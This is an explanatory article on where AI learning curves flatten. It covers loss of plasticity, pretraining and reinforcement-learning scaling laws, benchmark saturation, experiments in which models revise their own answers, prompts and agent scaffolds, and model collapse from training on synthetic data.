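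POET, a system from 2019, trains a population of agents, each on its own simulated terrain. It creates new terrains through small random changes and looks for challenging ones on which some agents do much better than others. It sometimes moves an agent to a different terrain, because a skill learned on one can help on another. POET's agents eventually solved terrains that direct training could not. Still, Hughes and colleagues expect POET to plateau once its agents can handle every terrain that its settings can describe. AdA, a DeepMind agent, practised on 25 billion variants of tasks in a simulated 3D world, and the novelty of its abilities began to level off after about a month. More tasks or a larger network would have kept it going for longer. In both systems, the task generator lets agents keep improving after they master any single task, but the range of tasks it can produce still limits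 how far they can go.

The definition requires a system to be unpredictable in one way. An observer who stopped watching would find its later products increasingly hard to predict. An observer who kept watching would still be surprised, but could make sense of each product afterwards. The products don't have to improve, so a system that invented increasingly strange board games could qualify even if none was more fun than the last.

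### Losing the ability to learn

The bakery program closes a tenth of the gap on its thousandth day, just as on its first. A neural network may not keep learning at the same rate, because it can lose plasticity, the ability to learn new things. In the bakery, this would be like the fraction *a* falling from 0.1 to 0.05, which would double the lag to 20 loaves. Loss of plasticity is different from forgetting, in which a network gets worse at old tasks.

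In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (2024), Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues demonstrated the problem with ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures. They trained a network to tell two kinds of object apart, such as cats and houses, then trained the same network on thousands more pairs, one after another. For each pair, the network went through 1,200 training images 250 times, and the researchers tested it on 200 images it had not seen. Later pairs were no harder than earlier ones, so a falling score meant the network was learning less well.

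On early pairs, the network classified up to 88% of the test images correctly. By the 2,000th pair, it did about as well as a linear network, a much simpler model without the layers that make deep learning powerful. With some settings, it did worse. In an earlier version of the study, *Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023), accuracy fell from 89% to 77%.

The same team also trained a simulated ant-like robot to walk. With the floor's friction held constant, a standard reinforcement learning method improved for about 3 million steps and then collapsed. After 20 million steps, the ant failed every attempt. This collapse is more troubling than the picture test result because the task had not changed.

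Many of the units in these networks (the small calculating elements that the weights connect) had gone dormant, meaning that their output was almost always zero, so they contributed little. Dohare and colleagues' remedy, continual backpropagation, adds one step to ordinary training. It scores each unit by the size of its output multiplied by the total size of its outgoing weights, averaged over time. At intervals, it gives the lowest-scoring unit new random incoming weights and sets its outgoing weights to zero, so that the change barely disturbs what the network already does. It also protects new units from replacement for a period, because their zero outgoing weights would otherwise give them the lowest scores.

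In one experiment, a network learned to recognise 100 kinds of object, adding five at a time. Without continual backpropagation, it ended 5% less accurate than a network retrained from scratch at each stage. Continual backpropagation, which replaced about one unit in a layer of 512 every 200 updates, eliminated this deficit.

Networks do seem to need some help to stay plastic, but it doesn't have to be random. Dohare and colleagues concluded that ordinary training is not enough and that lasting plasticity needs a source of randomness. One of their own results casts a little doubt on this: L2 regularisation, which pulls every weight slightly towards zero, kept the network improving over at least 5,000 picture pairs without any random resets. Robine, Höftmann and Harmeling (2026), in *Load Balancing Neurons*, returned to both picture tests. On the pairs, L2 regularisation kept accuracy high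 when they combined it with batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the network. On the 100 kinds of object, a variant that pulls the weights towards their starting values instead of zero beat continual backpropagation. The same variant was the only remedy that consistently helped both of the reinforcement learning methods in *Forager* (2026), although no remedy brought either method close to the study's reference program.

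The cause is less clear than the symptom. *Spectral Collapse Drives Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2025) notes that combining remedies tends to work best, which suggests that there are several causes. The damage may be reversible. In a small test in *Barriers for Learning in an Evolving World* (2025), a network recovered when the researchers switched it to continual backpropagation halfway through training.

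The picture tests may exaggerate the problem, because they switch abruptly from one task to another. Most real change is slower. For example, the word "sick" came to mean "cool" while people still used it to mean "ill". In *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?*, Liu and Mou (2026) blended each task gradually into the next, and networks lost much less plasticity. They argue that after a small change the old solution is still close to a good new one, whereas after a sudden switch the network can get stuck in a poor local optimum.

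### Plasticity in language models

Abrupt change cannot be the full explanation, though. In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) trained language models on eight languages in turn, using 5 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of each, then started again with the first. After each round, they trained a copy of the model on Vietnamese, which was not among the eight, measured how quickly it learned, and discarded the copy.

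At first, most of the models got better at learning Vietnamese, presumably because training on several languages helps with learning another. Eventually they all got worse. The smallest declined after the first round, while a model with 83 million weights, not counting those that only encode the vocabulary, didn't decline until the seventh. Three small models also declined when the researchers mixed all eight languages together from the start, so that the kind of training data never changed.

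Larger models lasted longer. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues fitted this formula to the results:

$$T = 1.3 \times 10^{-5} \cdot P^{0.83}$$

P is the number of weights, and T is the number of 5-billion-token blocks before the decline begins. The exponent is below 1, so a model ten times larger trains on only about 6.7 times as many tokens before the decline. With the unrounded exponent, the formula gives 1.8 trillion tokens for a model with a billion weights and about 9 trillion for one with seven billion.

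Those last two figures are extrapolations, since the largest model in the experiment had 314 million weights. The measured effects were also small. That model's score on Vietnamese improved by a little over 1.5% before the trend reversed. The team looked for warning signs inside the networks, including dormant units and growing weights, but none matched the decline in every model. The evidence so far suggests that language models decline slowly under long training, but it doesn't show that this has held back any commercial model.

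Starting again with a fresh network restores plasticity, but it also erases everything a language model has learned. For this reason, in *FIRE* (2026), a language model that had lost plasticity still did at least as well on new text as one that had been completely reset.

### Products that learn in use

Loss of plasticity is one reason developers switch learning off before they release a model. Another, according to Dohare and colleagues, is that new data tends to change a trained network too much or too little, and nobody fully understands why. In 2024 the usual way to add a lot of new data was to discard the old network and train a new one on all the data, old and new, which could cost millions of dollars for a large language model.

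By early 2026 the leading developers wanted to change this. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in January that Google was looking into models that keep learning from the real world after training, according to Axios' *Models that improve on their own are AI's next big thing*. He spoke only about Google's research. He also warned that the real world is much messier than a board game, where a program can easily check whether a planned move is legal. Agents with fixed weights, like the one in the simulated bank, could already keep notes on past tasks.

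*Position* (2026) argues that systems trained by reinforcement learning should keep updating whenever their users can measure how well the systems perform. Training a model, freezing it and later replacing it turns one long problem into a series of separate ones.

The resulting error depends on how often the replacements come. A bakery forecast that never changed would fall one loaf further behind every day. If someone corrected it fully, but only every 20 days, it would be between 0 and 19 loaves short, or 9.5 on average. That is slightly better than the program that learns every evening and stays 10 loaves behind.

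## Where the learning curves of large AI models flatten

Developers freeze a large language model before release and later replace it, so progress depends on each new training run producing a better model than the last. The two main stages of a run are pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text, and reinforcement learning, which then rewards it for solving problems. Researchers have measured how the gains in both stages shrink as runs get larger.

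### A floor under the prediction error

Pretraining minimizes the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token. If the model gave the actual next token a probability of p, its loss on that token is −ln p. The loss is 0 when p is 100%, 0.69 when p is 50%, and 2.3 when p is 10%. The reported loss is the average over a large amount of text.

Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, described how this average depends on the size of the training run. They trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to over 16 billion parameters (another word for weights), and fitted this formula to the final losses:

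$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The term A/N^α is the loss from the model being too small to capture every pattern in the text, and B/D^β is the loss from having seen too little text. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. It should equal the entropy of the text, which is the part that even an ideal predictor could not know in advance. For example, after the words "my sister's name is", a perfect predictor could only assign probabilities to likely names.

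With α = 0.34, halving the parameter term takes

$$2^{1/0.34} \approx 7.7$$

times as many parameters. Halving it again takes 59 times as many as at the start, and halving it ten times takes about 700 million times as many. The term never reaches zero, so a larger model always does a little better. But all of those gains together can never exceed the size of the term today, which is how a curve can improve forever and still approach a floor.

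The 2022 numbers are now mainly of historical interest. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of the data points from the colours of the dots in a published chart and refitted the formula.

| Fit | E | A | α | B | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 1.69 | 406 | 0.339 | 411 | 0.285 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.82 | 482 | 0.348 | 2,085 | 0.366 |

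The original fit produced a well-known estimate of where language models stop improving. Its main fault was that the fitting program averaged its errors instead of summing them, which made it stop before it converged. The correction matters most for data. Halving the data term takes about 11 times as much text under the old fit and 6.7 times as much under the new one.

The new fit also suggests that large models may be close to the floor. Hoffmann and colleagues used their results to build Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. The formula puts its loss at 1.97, of which 1.82 is the floor, 0.08 comes from limited size and 0.08 from limited data. Halving both of the smaller terms would lower the loss by 4%, to 1.90, but would take about 49 times as much compute, since compute grows with parameters multiplied by tokens.

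However, 1.82 is an extrapolation for one collection of text, divided into tokens in one particular way, and not a known constant of language. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that the formula describes the original data well but predicts less accurately the further new runs exceed the old ones in compute. Developers also no longer aim only for the lowest loss per unit of training compute. Many train a small model on far more text than Chinchilla's 20 tokens per parameter because a small model is cheaper to run, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains.

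### What a small gain in loss is worth

A 4% reduction in loss from a 49-fold scale-up may matter more than it appears to, because the loss averages over all tokens, including the many that every model gets right and the many that no model could predict. The gain may be concentrated in the few tokens that decide whether an answer is correct.

Suppose a proof takes 1,000 tokens and a single wrong token ruins it. A model that gets 0.2% of tokens wrong completes the proof 14% of the time. A model that gets 0.1% wrong completes it 37% of the time, although its loss is only about 0.001 lower per token.

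OpenAI has published figures of its own for this. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, reports log-perplexity, another name for the loss, measured on OpenAI's internal code. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. At about 0.76, he writes, a model started to produce groundbreaking results on open problems in mathematics. The typical probability that the model gave to the right token had risen from 37% to 47%. (These losses are not comparable with Chinchilla's, because the text is different.)

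Pachocki does not know how low the loss on this data can go. He expects it to fall more slowly as models approach that floor, while each small improvement in loss brings a larger gain in ability. The proof example shows why that is possible, but it remains a prediction. Some improvements also do not show up in the loss at all. For example, letting a model write out its reasoning before it answers makes it much more capable without changing its pretraining loss.

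### Reinforcement learning follows an S-shaped curve

After pretraining, developers give the model problems whose answers a program can check, mostly in maths and code. The model attempts each problem several times, and training makes successful attempts more likely. Success rates cannot exceed 100%, so the curve has to bend somewhere. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, describe it with this formula:

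$$R_C = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

R_C is the success rate after an amount of compute C, and R_0 is the rate at the start. A is the ceiling that the curve approaches, C_mid is the compute that achieves half of the possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. (A and B have nothing to do with the A and B in the pretraining formula.)

Suppose a model starts at 21% and has a ceiling of 61%, with C_mid = 5,000 GPU-hours and B = 2. A GPU-hour is one AI chip running for one hour.

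| Compute (GPU-hours) | Success rate |
|---|---|
| 2,500 | 29.0% |
| 5,000 | 41.0% |
| 10,000 | 53.0% |
| 20,000 | 58.6% |
| 40,000 | 60.4% |
| 80,000 | 60.8% |

Doubling the compute from 5,000 GPU-hours adds 12 percentage points. Doubling it from 40,000 adds less than half a point.

Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to test this. Most of their runs trained a model with 8 billion weights on maths problems. Every 100 steps, they measured its success rate on 1,000 problems kept out of training, with 16 attempts at each. For the longest run, they fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours, and it closely matched the next 50,000. Three separate runs of the same recipe produced ceilings within about 2 percentage points of each other. In this setting, researchers could forecast the level of a plateau well before the model reached it.

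Some design choices raised the ceiling. The software that generates the attempts and the software that updates the weights calculate slightly different probabilities for the same token. More precise arithmetic in the model's last layer reduced this mismatch and raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%. Changing the rule for how much each attempt may alter the weights also raised it considerably. Larger batches of problems and longer reasoning, up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000, slowed learning at first but raised the ceiling. A much larger model also had a higher ceiling, and it overtook the small one with a sixth of the compute.

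Other choices mainly changed how fast the model improved. One method cut the time chips spend waiting between generating attempts and updating the weights, so the model reached nearly the same ceiling much sooner. Different ways of rescaling the rewards made little difference to the speed or the ceiling.

When Khatri and colleagues combined their best choices and then undid them one at a time, the ceiling barely moved. Even the more precise arithmetic made little difference to the small model. The ingredients apparently compensate for one another, so the ceiling depends on the recipe as a whole rather than on a fixed amount added by each ingredient. It is also specific to one model and one set of problems, which the training goes through repeatedly.

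Most developers never see this plateau because, according to *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), it usually appears far beyond the compute available to most training runs. Before that point, a simpler formula, in which every doubling of compute improves performance by the same amount, fits about as well as the S-curve. Both explain more than 99% of the variation on average. The simpler formula has no plateau, so a good fit to the early part of a run is poor evidence of where the run will level off.

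### Whether the training adds abilities

In 2025 researchers argued about whether reinforcement learning teaches a language model anything new. Yang Yue and colleagues at Tsinghua University compared models before and after such training, giving them from one to hundreds of attempts at each problem. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models solved more problems when given enough attempts. Yue's team concluded that the training mainly makes a model more reliable at what it can already do, and may even narrow the range of problems it can solve.

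Suppose the original model solves each of two problems 2% of the time. With 256 attempts at each, it will almost certainly solve both at least once. After training, it solves one of them 90% of the time and never solves the other. Its average success rate on a single attempt has risen from 2% to 45%, but it now solves only one of the two problems, however many attempts it gets.

One reply was that the training had been too short. ProRL trained a small model, with 1.5 billion weights, for 16,000 GPU-hours on a mix of reasoning tasks. According to Khatri and colleagues, the longer training uncovered ways of solving problems that were beyond the original model. Xumeng Wen and colleagues replied that some correct answers could be lucky guesses. The answers in a popular maths competition are whole numbers below 1,000, so a model with hundreds of attempts can sometimes reach the right one through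 faulty reasoning. When another language model also checked the reasoning, the trained models stayed ahead of the original ones even with many attempts.

Reliability is most of what matters to someone who needs one correct answer, and both sides agree that it improves. The dispute matters more for the limit on what the model can learn to solve, because this kind of training learns only from differences between attempts. If all 16 attempts at a problem fail, the model learns nothing from it. A problem that the model solves once in 1,000 attempts produces at least one success in about 1.6% of groups of 16, so the model can learn from it slowly. If the model never solves a problem, it has to learn from easier ones first.

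ProRL suggests that long training can do this, but its model is small and still has a lot to learn, so the result may not carry over to the largest systems. OpenAI's later success in mathematics is also inconclusive. Pachocki dates it to the switch to a model with a lower pretraining loss, so reinforcement learning may not be the cause.

### One curve on top of another

When the gains from one method flatten, developers can turn to another. Overall progress is then a stack of S-curves, and if new methods arrive often enough, the total can look almost like a straight line.

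OpenAI's models seem to have gone through a plateau in pretraining. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that the company's pretraining loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Yet the models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, rose from 126 to 153 over that period. Most of that gain must have come from elsewhere, and Mowshowitz credits the training after pretraining and the shift to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. The loss began to fall again from GPT-5.3 onwards, so pretraining had not reached its ceiling. Pachocki attributes the steep fall in 2026 mostly to long-term research and investment in computing power.

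The flat stretch could partly be an artefact of measurement. OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens during those years, which affects the loss per token. The researcher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is such an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but does not rule it out.

Compute for reinforcement learning also grew so fast because it started small. Reinforcement learning for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a Chinese reasoning model, took only 3.75% as much compute as pretraining, according to Khatri and colleagues. OpenAI used more than ten times as much compute for reinforcement learning on its model o3 as on its predecessor, o1. Starting from 3.75%, one tenfold increase brings reinforcement learning to 37.5% of pretraining compute, and a second brings it to almost four times pretraining compute. A developer can make only a few such increases before reinforcement learning takes up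 most of the compute used to train the model.

In *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (October 2025), Bengio, Clare and Prunkl noted that the year's gains had come largely without bigger training runs. They took this as a sign that more techniques remained to be found, and that continued improvement was more likely than a plateau. Improvement did continue over the following year. But their argument depends on a supply of new methods, and a learning curve can't show whether that supply is running out, because gains from one method slow in the same way whether or not another will replace it.

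### When a test runs out before the ability does

Scores on a benchmark can also flatten because models have solved almost all of its problems. Tier 4, the hardest part of the FrontierMath benchmark, is a set of research-level maths problems from the research institute Epoch AI. When Epoch AI launched it in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of its 50 problems. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43 problems, according to the Chinese outlet QbitAI. It then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated.

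The two scores come from different sets of problems, because Epoch AI had found errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. But the errors cannot explain much of the rise. Even if 42% of the Tier 4 problems had been impossible to get right, a score of 5% would have meant solving less than 9% of the rest.

The mathematics score has reached its ceiling, as has the score on the software repair tasks in SWE-bench, but mathematics still has plenty of unsolved problems for a better model to solve. In noughts and crosses, by contrast, ability itself has reached its limit because players can't improve beyond perfect play.

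Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, examined 60 benchmarks for language models and found that nearly half were saturated. They call a benchmark saturated when the best models' scores are too close to distinguish reliably and near the maximum possible score. If the scores are close together but far below the maximum, they call it stagnated. A stagnated benchmark can become useful again when a new kind of model arrives.

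They acknowledge that their measure cannot fully separate the two cases. It compares the gap between the best and fifth-best models with the expected random error, and uses the best score so far in place of the true maximum. If the top five models all scored about 30%, the benchmark would still count as highly saturated. The figure of nearly half is therefore better evidence that tests no longer distinguish between models than that models have mastered what the tests cover.

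### Epoch's index up to September 2026

Epoch AI built its index because individual benchmarks kept saturating. The index draws on more than three dozen benchmarks and estimates the difficulty of each from the results of models that took several of them, so that new, harder tests can replace old ones. The units are arbitrary. Globaia, which charts the index, explains that Claude 3.5 Sonnet is set at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and that only the difference between two models' scores is meaningful.

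The index shows no plateau. In data up to 1 September 2026, Epoch AI found that the best score had risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. Models without such reasoning had improved by 6 points a year. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI dated the change in pace to April 2024 and found a rise from about 8 points a year to about 15. The effect of reasoning training is also visible in individual models. OpenAI's o1 scored 143 in December 2024, while GPT-4.5, a large model without that training, scored 138 two months later.

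Short flat stretches do occur. Claude Fable 5 set a record of 162.5 on 9 June 2026, and no other model in the data beat it before September. The record fell behind the trend line, which had reached 165 by late August. GPT-6 Astra then scored 167, according to Epoch AI's September assessment. From GPT-5 in August 2025 to Astra, the record rose by about 16 points a year.

Epoch AI's trend line reaches about 168 in mid-November 2026, with a 90% prediction interval of roughly 164 to 174 for the next record-setting model. A record slightly above Astra's would fall well within that range, so it would not show that progress had stalled or sped up.

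## What happens when a model is set to improve itself

People chose most of the changes behind the rise in Epoch AI's index. Researchers have also run smaller experiments in which the model makes the changes. In the most limited experiments, the model can alter only a single answer. In less limited ones, it can rewrite its own prompt or scaffold, or produce training data for its successor.

### Revising an answer

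In *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?*, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.5 the abstracts of 50 papers from ICML 2025, a machine learning conference, and asked the model to make each abstract clearer and more concise without changing any claim or number. They then fed each result back with the same instruction, for ten rounds in all. After each round, they counted the single-character changes between the old and new versions, as a share of the text's length.

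With the model's randomness set to zero, the first round changed 5.9% of the text and the last 0.03%. An abstract first came back unchanged after 2.6 rounds on average. At the normal setting the edits also shrank, but towards a small floor instead of zero. This curve fits the averages closely:

$$\Delta_t \approx 0.0585\,e^{-0.923\,t} + 0.0070$$

Δ is the share of the text that changes, and t counts the rounds from zero. Δ falls from 6.6% to 3.0% to 1.6% over the first three rounds and eventually levels off at 0.7%. The part above 0.7% shrinks by about 60% each round, because e to the power −0.923 is about 0.4. Once Δ levels off, the model is changing only punctuation and minor wording, so the text has nearly converged.

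It is less certain whether the text also got better. Another language model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, rated ten of the abstracts and preferred the tenth revision every time. Its average mark for conciseness was 3.9 out of 5 for the originals, 4.2 after one round and 5.0 after ten. The rise from 4.2 to 5.0 is odd, because most of the editing was over within a round or two. Perhaps the small later edits mattered, or perhaps one language model gives higher marks to prose that another has edited. The text settles when GPT-5.5 has no more changes to make, but a human editor might still find plenty.

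Abstracts are also an easy case, because the instruction lets the model change only the wording. When an answer may be wrong, the model has to notice the mistake before it can fix it. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) reports that gains from self-criticism usually level off within a few rounds. It also cites a 2024 study by Huang and colleagues, in which models without outside feedback often got worse at reasoning problems after revising their answers.

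Code provides better feedback, because tests can show when it fails. In *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026) gave two Claude models up to four rounds to fix each of 55 real software faults, and scored each attempt by the share of tests it passed. For the stronger model, Sonnet, the best score so far rose by an average of 0.156, then 0.068, then 0.029. For the weaker Haiku 4.5, the gains were 0.097, 0.036 and 0.033. Some of this decline occurs because a solved fault adds zero to every later average, and the faults that remain are the hard ones.

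### Rewriting a prompt

A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that a model reads before every conversation. In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) let six models write their own, starting from an empty prompt. In each round, the model drafted a new prompt and tried it out in conversations with a copy of itself. It could then adopt the draft, reject it, or end the run by declaring that further changes would not help.

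Each model did nine runs. In three it was instructed to create a better version of itself, in three to make itself happier, and in three the instruction set no goal. Runs normally stopped at 20 versions unless the model ended them earlier.

Both Claude models ended all nine of their runs, after about three versions on average. GPT-4o ended one of nine. Stroganov let one GPT-4o run continue to version 101 to see whether the model would eventually stop, and it did not. The prompt stayed at 200 to 300 words for most of that run, but about 30% of the distinct words were new in each version. Version 50 kept the eight sections of version 49 and changed labels such as "Enhanced" to "Unbounded".

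Other models also failed to settle, but in different ways. Late in its runs on the "better version" instruction, Grok-4 often added only a word or two per version. In one run, Gemini-3 Pro invented characters, among them a Weaver and a Gardener. Each new character criticised the one before, and the same few returned every four or five versions, a cycle similar to that of the rock-paper-scissors program that always beats its latest opponent.

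Stroganov then checked whether the new versions were better. For each of a sample of changes made under the "better version" instruction, he took a question that the model had used for testing and generated one answer with the old prompt and one with the new. The same model, still running on the old prompt, picked the better answer without being told which prompt had produced each one. It judged each pair once in each order, and Stroganov counted the result only if both verdicts agreed.

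| Model | Runs it ended, of 9 | Drafts it rejected | New version better | Old version better | No reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9 | 72% | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9 | 68% | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Grok-4 | 6 | 18% | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| GPT-5.1 | 4 | 16% | 3 | 8 | 7 |
| Gemini-3 Pro | 2 | 44% | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| GPT-4o | 1 | 4% | 0 | 0 | 20 |

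The Claude models did best, mostly because of the first prompt they wrote. They made only six later changes in total, of which two improved the results, two worsened them and two made no difference. By their own judgement, then, they missed little improvement by stopping early. GPT-5.1 made its answers worse more often than better, apparently because its prompts grew long and its answers grew wordy. Across all five models, a self-written prompt beat no prompt in only 9 of 16 comparisons.

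GPT-4o's 20 ties are hard to interpret because every one of its verdicts flipped when the order of the answers changed. This would happen if the two answers were equally good, but also if GPT-4o tends to choose whichever answer comes first, even when one is better.

The study has other weaknesses. Each model judged itself, the study used no standard benchmark, and three runs per instruction is few. The companies' hidden default settings may explain some of the differences between models. Stroganov discloses that Claude helped write the paper. The difference in stopping is too large to be an accident of a few runs, but it reflects when a model judges that it is finished, which may have little to do with how good the prompt is. None of the 631 notes justifying the models' changes mentioned that an apparent improvement might be due to chance.

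The instruction also affected whether models ended a run. They ended 83% of the runs without a goal, but only 39% of those that asked for a better version. A request for a "better" version has no natural end point, whereas Wu and colleagues' editing instruction included one.

### Rewriting the scaffold

A scaffold is ordinary code, so an agent that can program can edit its own. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) presents a system of the same name built to do this. It is named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical design that changes itself only after proving that the change helps. The Darwin Gödel Machine tests each change instead.

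The program starts with one simple agent that runs on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and has two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and editing files. In each of 80 rounds, the program picks an agent from an archive, favouring those with high scores and few working descendants. The chosen agent studies the logs of its own test results, proposes one new feature and writes it into its code, but the weights of the underlying model never change. The resulting agent attempts a set of coding tasks. It joins the archive if it can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent.

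The best agent's success rate rose from 20% to 50% on the SWE-bench repair tasks and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, a test in several programming languages. Most of the discoveries were practical. One agent replaced whole-file editing with a tool that changes a few lines, and others made several attempts at a task and had a model choose the best.

The Polyglot result also shows that this kind of search can overstate how good an agent is. The best agent scored 38% on the 50 tasks that guided the search, but only 30.7% on the full benchmark. If a search produces 80 agents and keeps the one with the highest score on a small test, some of that score is luck. The SWE-bench figures also come from tasks that the search used, so the true gain there may be somewhat smaller. Some of the improvement was real, though, because the agent that the system found with Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 59.5% against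 the original agent's 19% when the researchers switched both to the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

To test whether the agents also got better at improving themselves, Zhang and colleagues ran a version in which the original agent wrote every change. That version's gains soon tapered off. Another version kept no archive and always built on the latest agent, and one bad change made later progress harder. The full system outperformed both. Its best agent had two ancestors that scored worse than their parents, so a search that accepted only improvements would have missed it.

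A run on SWE-bench took about two weeks, or one new agent every four hours, and the fees for using the models were significant. The team leaves open whether a longer run would have kept improving.

*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes two successors. The Huxley-Gödel Machine guides its search by how productive an agent's whole line of descendants is, and Live-SWE-Agent builds itself new tools in the middle of a task. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) lists others, including a system that evolves agents in groups.

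In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a fixed procedure written by people turns test results into an instruction about what to improve next. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), the most relevant successor, lets the agent rewrite that procedure as well. The agents gave themselves a lasting memory and a way to track their performance. The researchers then took agents that had evolved on reviewing papers and designing rewards for robots, and had them produce agents that grade olympiad mathematics. The evolved agents were still good at producing agents for this new task, and nearly all of the advantage came from the part of the program that makes changes, not the part that does the task.

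This is better evidence of recursive self-improvement (RSI) than a rising coding score, because the skill that carried over was improving agents. But the team does not claim that the improvement is unbounded or speeds itself up. The model, tasks and scoring all stayed fixed.

### The most that revision can gain

Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues prove a simple limit on loops of this kind. Let V be the quality of a draft on a scale from 0 to 1, z₀ the first draft, and η the average gain in round t. Then

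$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \eta_t \le 1 - V(z_0)$$

The total gain cannot exceed 1 minus the starting quality. If a program starts at 0.60 and each round closes 30% of the remaining gap, its quality rises to 0.72, 0.80 and 0.86 over the first three rounds. The gains are 0.12, 0.084 and 0.059, and their sum never exceeds 0.40, however long the loop runs.

The paper describes this as strict diminishing returns, which is a little too strong, because gains have to fade eventually but don't have to shrink at every step. For example, ten gains of 0.01 followed by one of 0.25 would satisfy the inequality. The inequality also doesn't determine how soon gains fade. A loop that closes 0.1% of the remaining gap each round needs nearly 700 rounds to close half of the original gap.

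The proof assumes that every round improves the draft on average and that quality has a fixed maximum. Its conclusion depends mostly on the second assumption, which holds for the share of tests passed, since that cannot exceed 1, but not for the length of task that an agent can complete. Going from 99% to 99.9% on a test adds only 0.009 to the score but makes failures ten times rarer.

If neither the model nor the scaffold changes, the loop can only search among drafts it could already reach. A new scaffold may extend that range. For example, an agent might write a script that runs tests in isolation, then reuse it in later rounds to check fixes it could not check before. But Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues assume that every frozen model has a final ceiling, the best result it could reach with any scaffold it is able to build. On that assumption, the Darwin Gödel Machine would eventually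 level off too, and only new weights or a new model design could improve it further.

Adding agents doesn't raise the system's maximum performance if it simply keeps the best answer, because that answer still comes from one of them. A majority vote could in principle outperform every individual agent if the agents fail on different tasks, but in the coding experiment they mostly failed on the same ones. Of 30 agents from one model family, a majority failed on 23 of the 55 faults, and there was at least one on which all 30 failed.

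The evidence fits this account but doesn't prove it. The same team examined 401 sessions of AI-assisted programming at a software company. In 70% of the sessions with more than one saved change, the changes got smaller as the session went on. But the team found the same pattern in 9,395 sessions by human programmers from before AI tools, so it may be common to all editing.

The team proposes a better experiment but has not run it. The experiment would hold the model fixed, give it one scaffold after another, and count how many tasks it can solve at least once in many tries with each. The Darwin Gödel Machine did hold its model fixed, and the success rate rose by 30 percentage points. That rise doesn't show that the agent became able to solve new tasks, since a success rate also rises if an agent solves the same tasks more reliably.

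### Training on its own output

New weights need training data, and a language model can write any amount of text. The simplest plan would be to train a successor on it. Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, set out why this gains nothing. If Q is the old model and R the new one, the expected loss of R on text from Q is

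$$\mathbb{E}_{X \sim Q}\left[-\log R(X)\right] = H(Q) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q \,\|\, R)$$

H(Q) is the entropy of the old model's text, which the new model can't change. The last term measures how far R's probabilities are from Q's. It is never negative and is zero only when the two models are identical, so the best possible successor is an exact copy.

A model might complete "the cat sat on the" with "mat" 60% of the time and "sofa" 40% of the time. A successor trained on that model's output has an average loss of 0.673 on this word if it predicts the same percentages, and 0.696 if it predicts 70% and 30%. Training would therefore push it back to 60% and 40%, even if people write "mat" 70% of the time.

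In practice the copy is slightly worse, because a successor is trained on only a finite sample. If a phrase makes up 1% of the old model's output and the sample contains 100 phrases, there is a 37% chance that it doesn't appear at all. The successor never produces it, and neither does any model after that. Zenil and colleagues give the exact average loss of diversity for a simple case in which each generation copies the frequencies in a sample of size N. If diversity is the chance that two random draws differ, each generation keeps, on average, a fraction 1 − 1/N of it. With samples of 100, about 37% of the original diversity is left after 100 generations.

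Researchers call this kind of decay model collapse. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues made the term widely known in 2024, when they trained a series of small language models, each on text generated by the one before. After nine generations, the model answered a prompt about medieval architecture by listing jackrabbits with tails of different colours. The same year, Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues found that even a very small share of synthetic data could stop larger training sets from improving a model.

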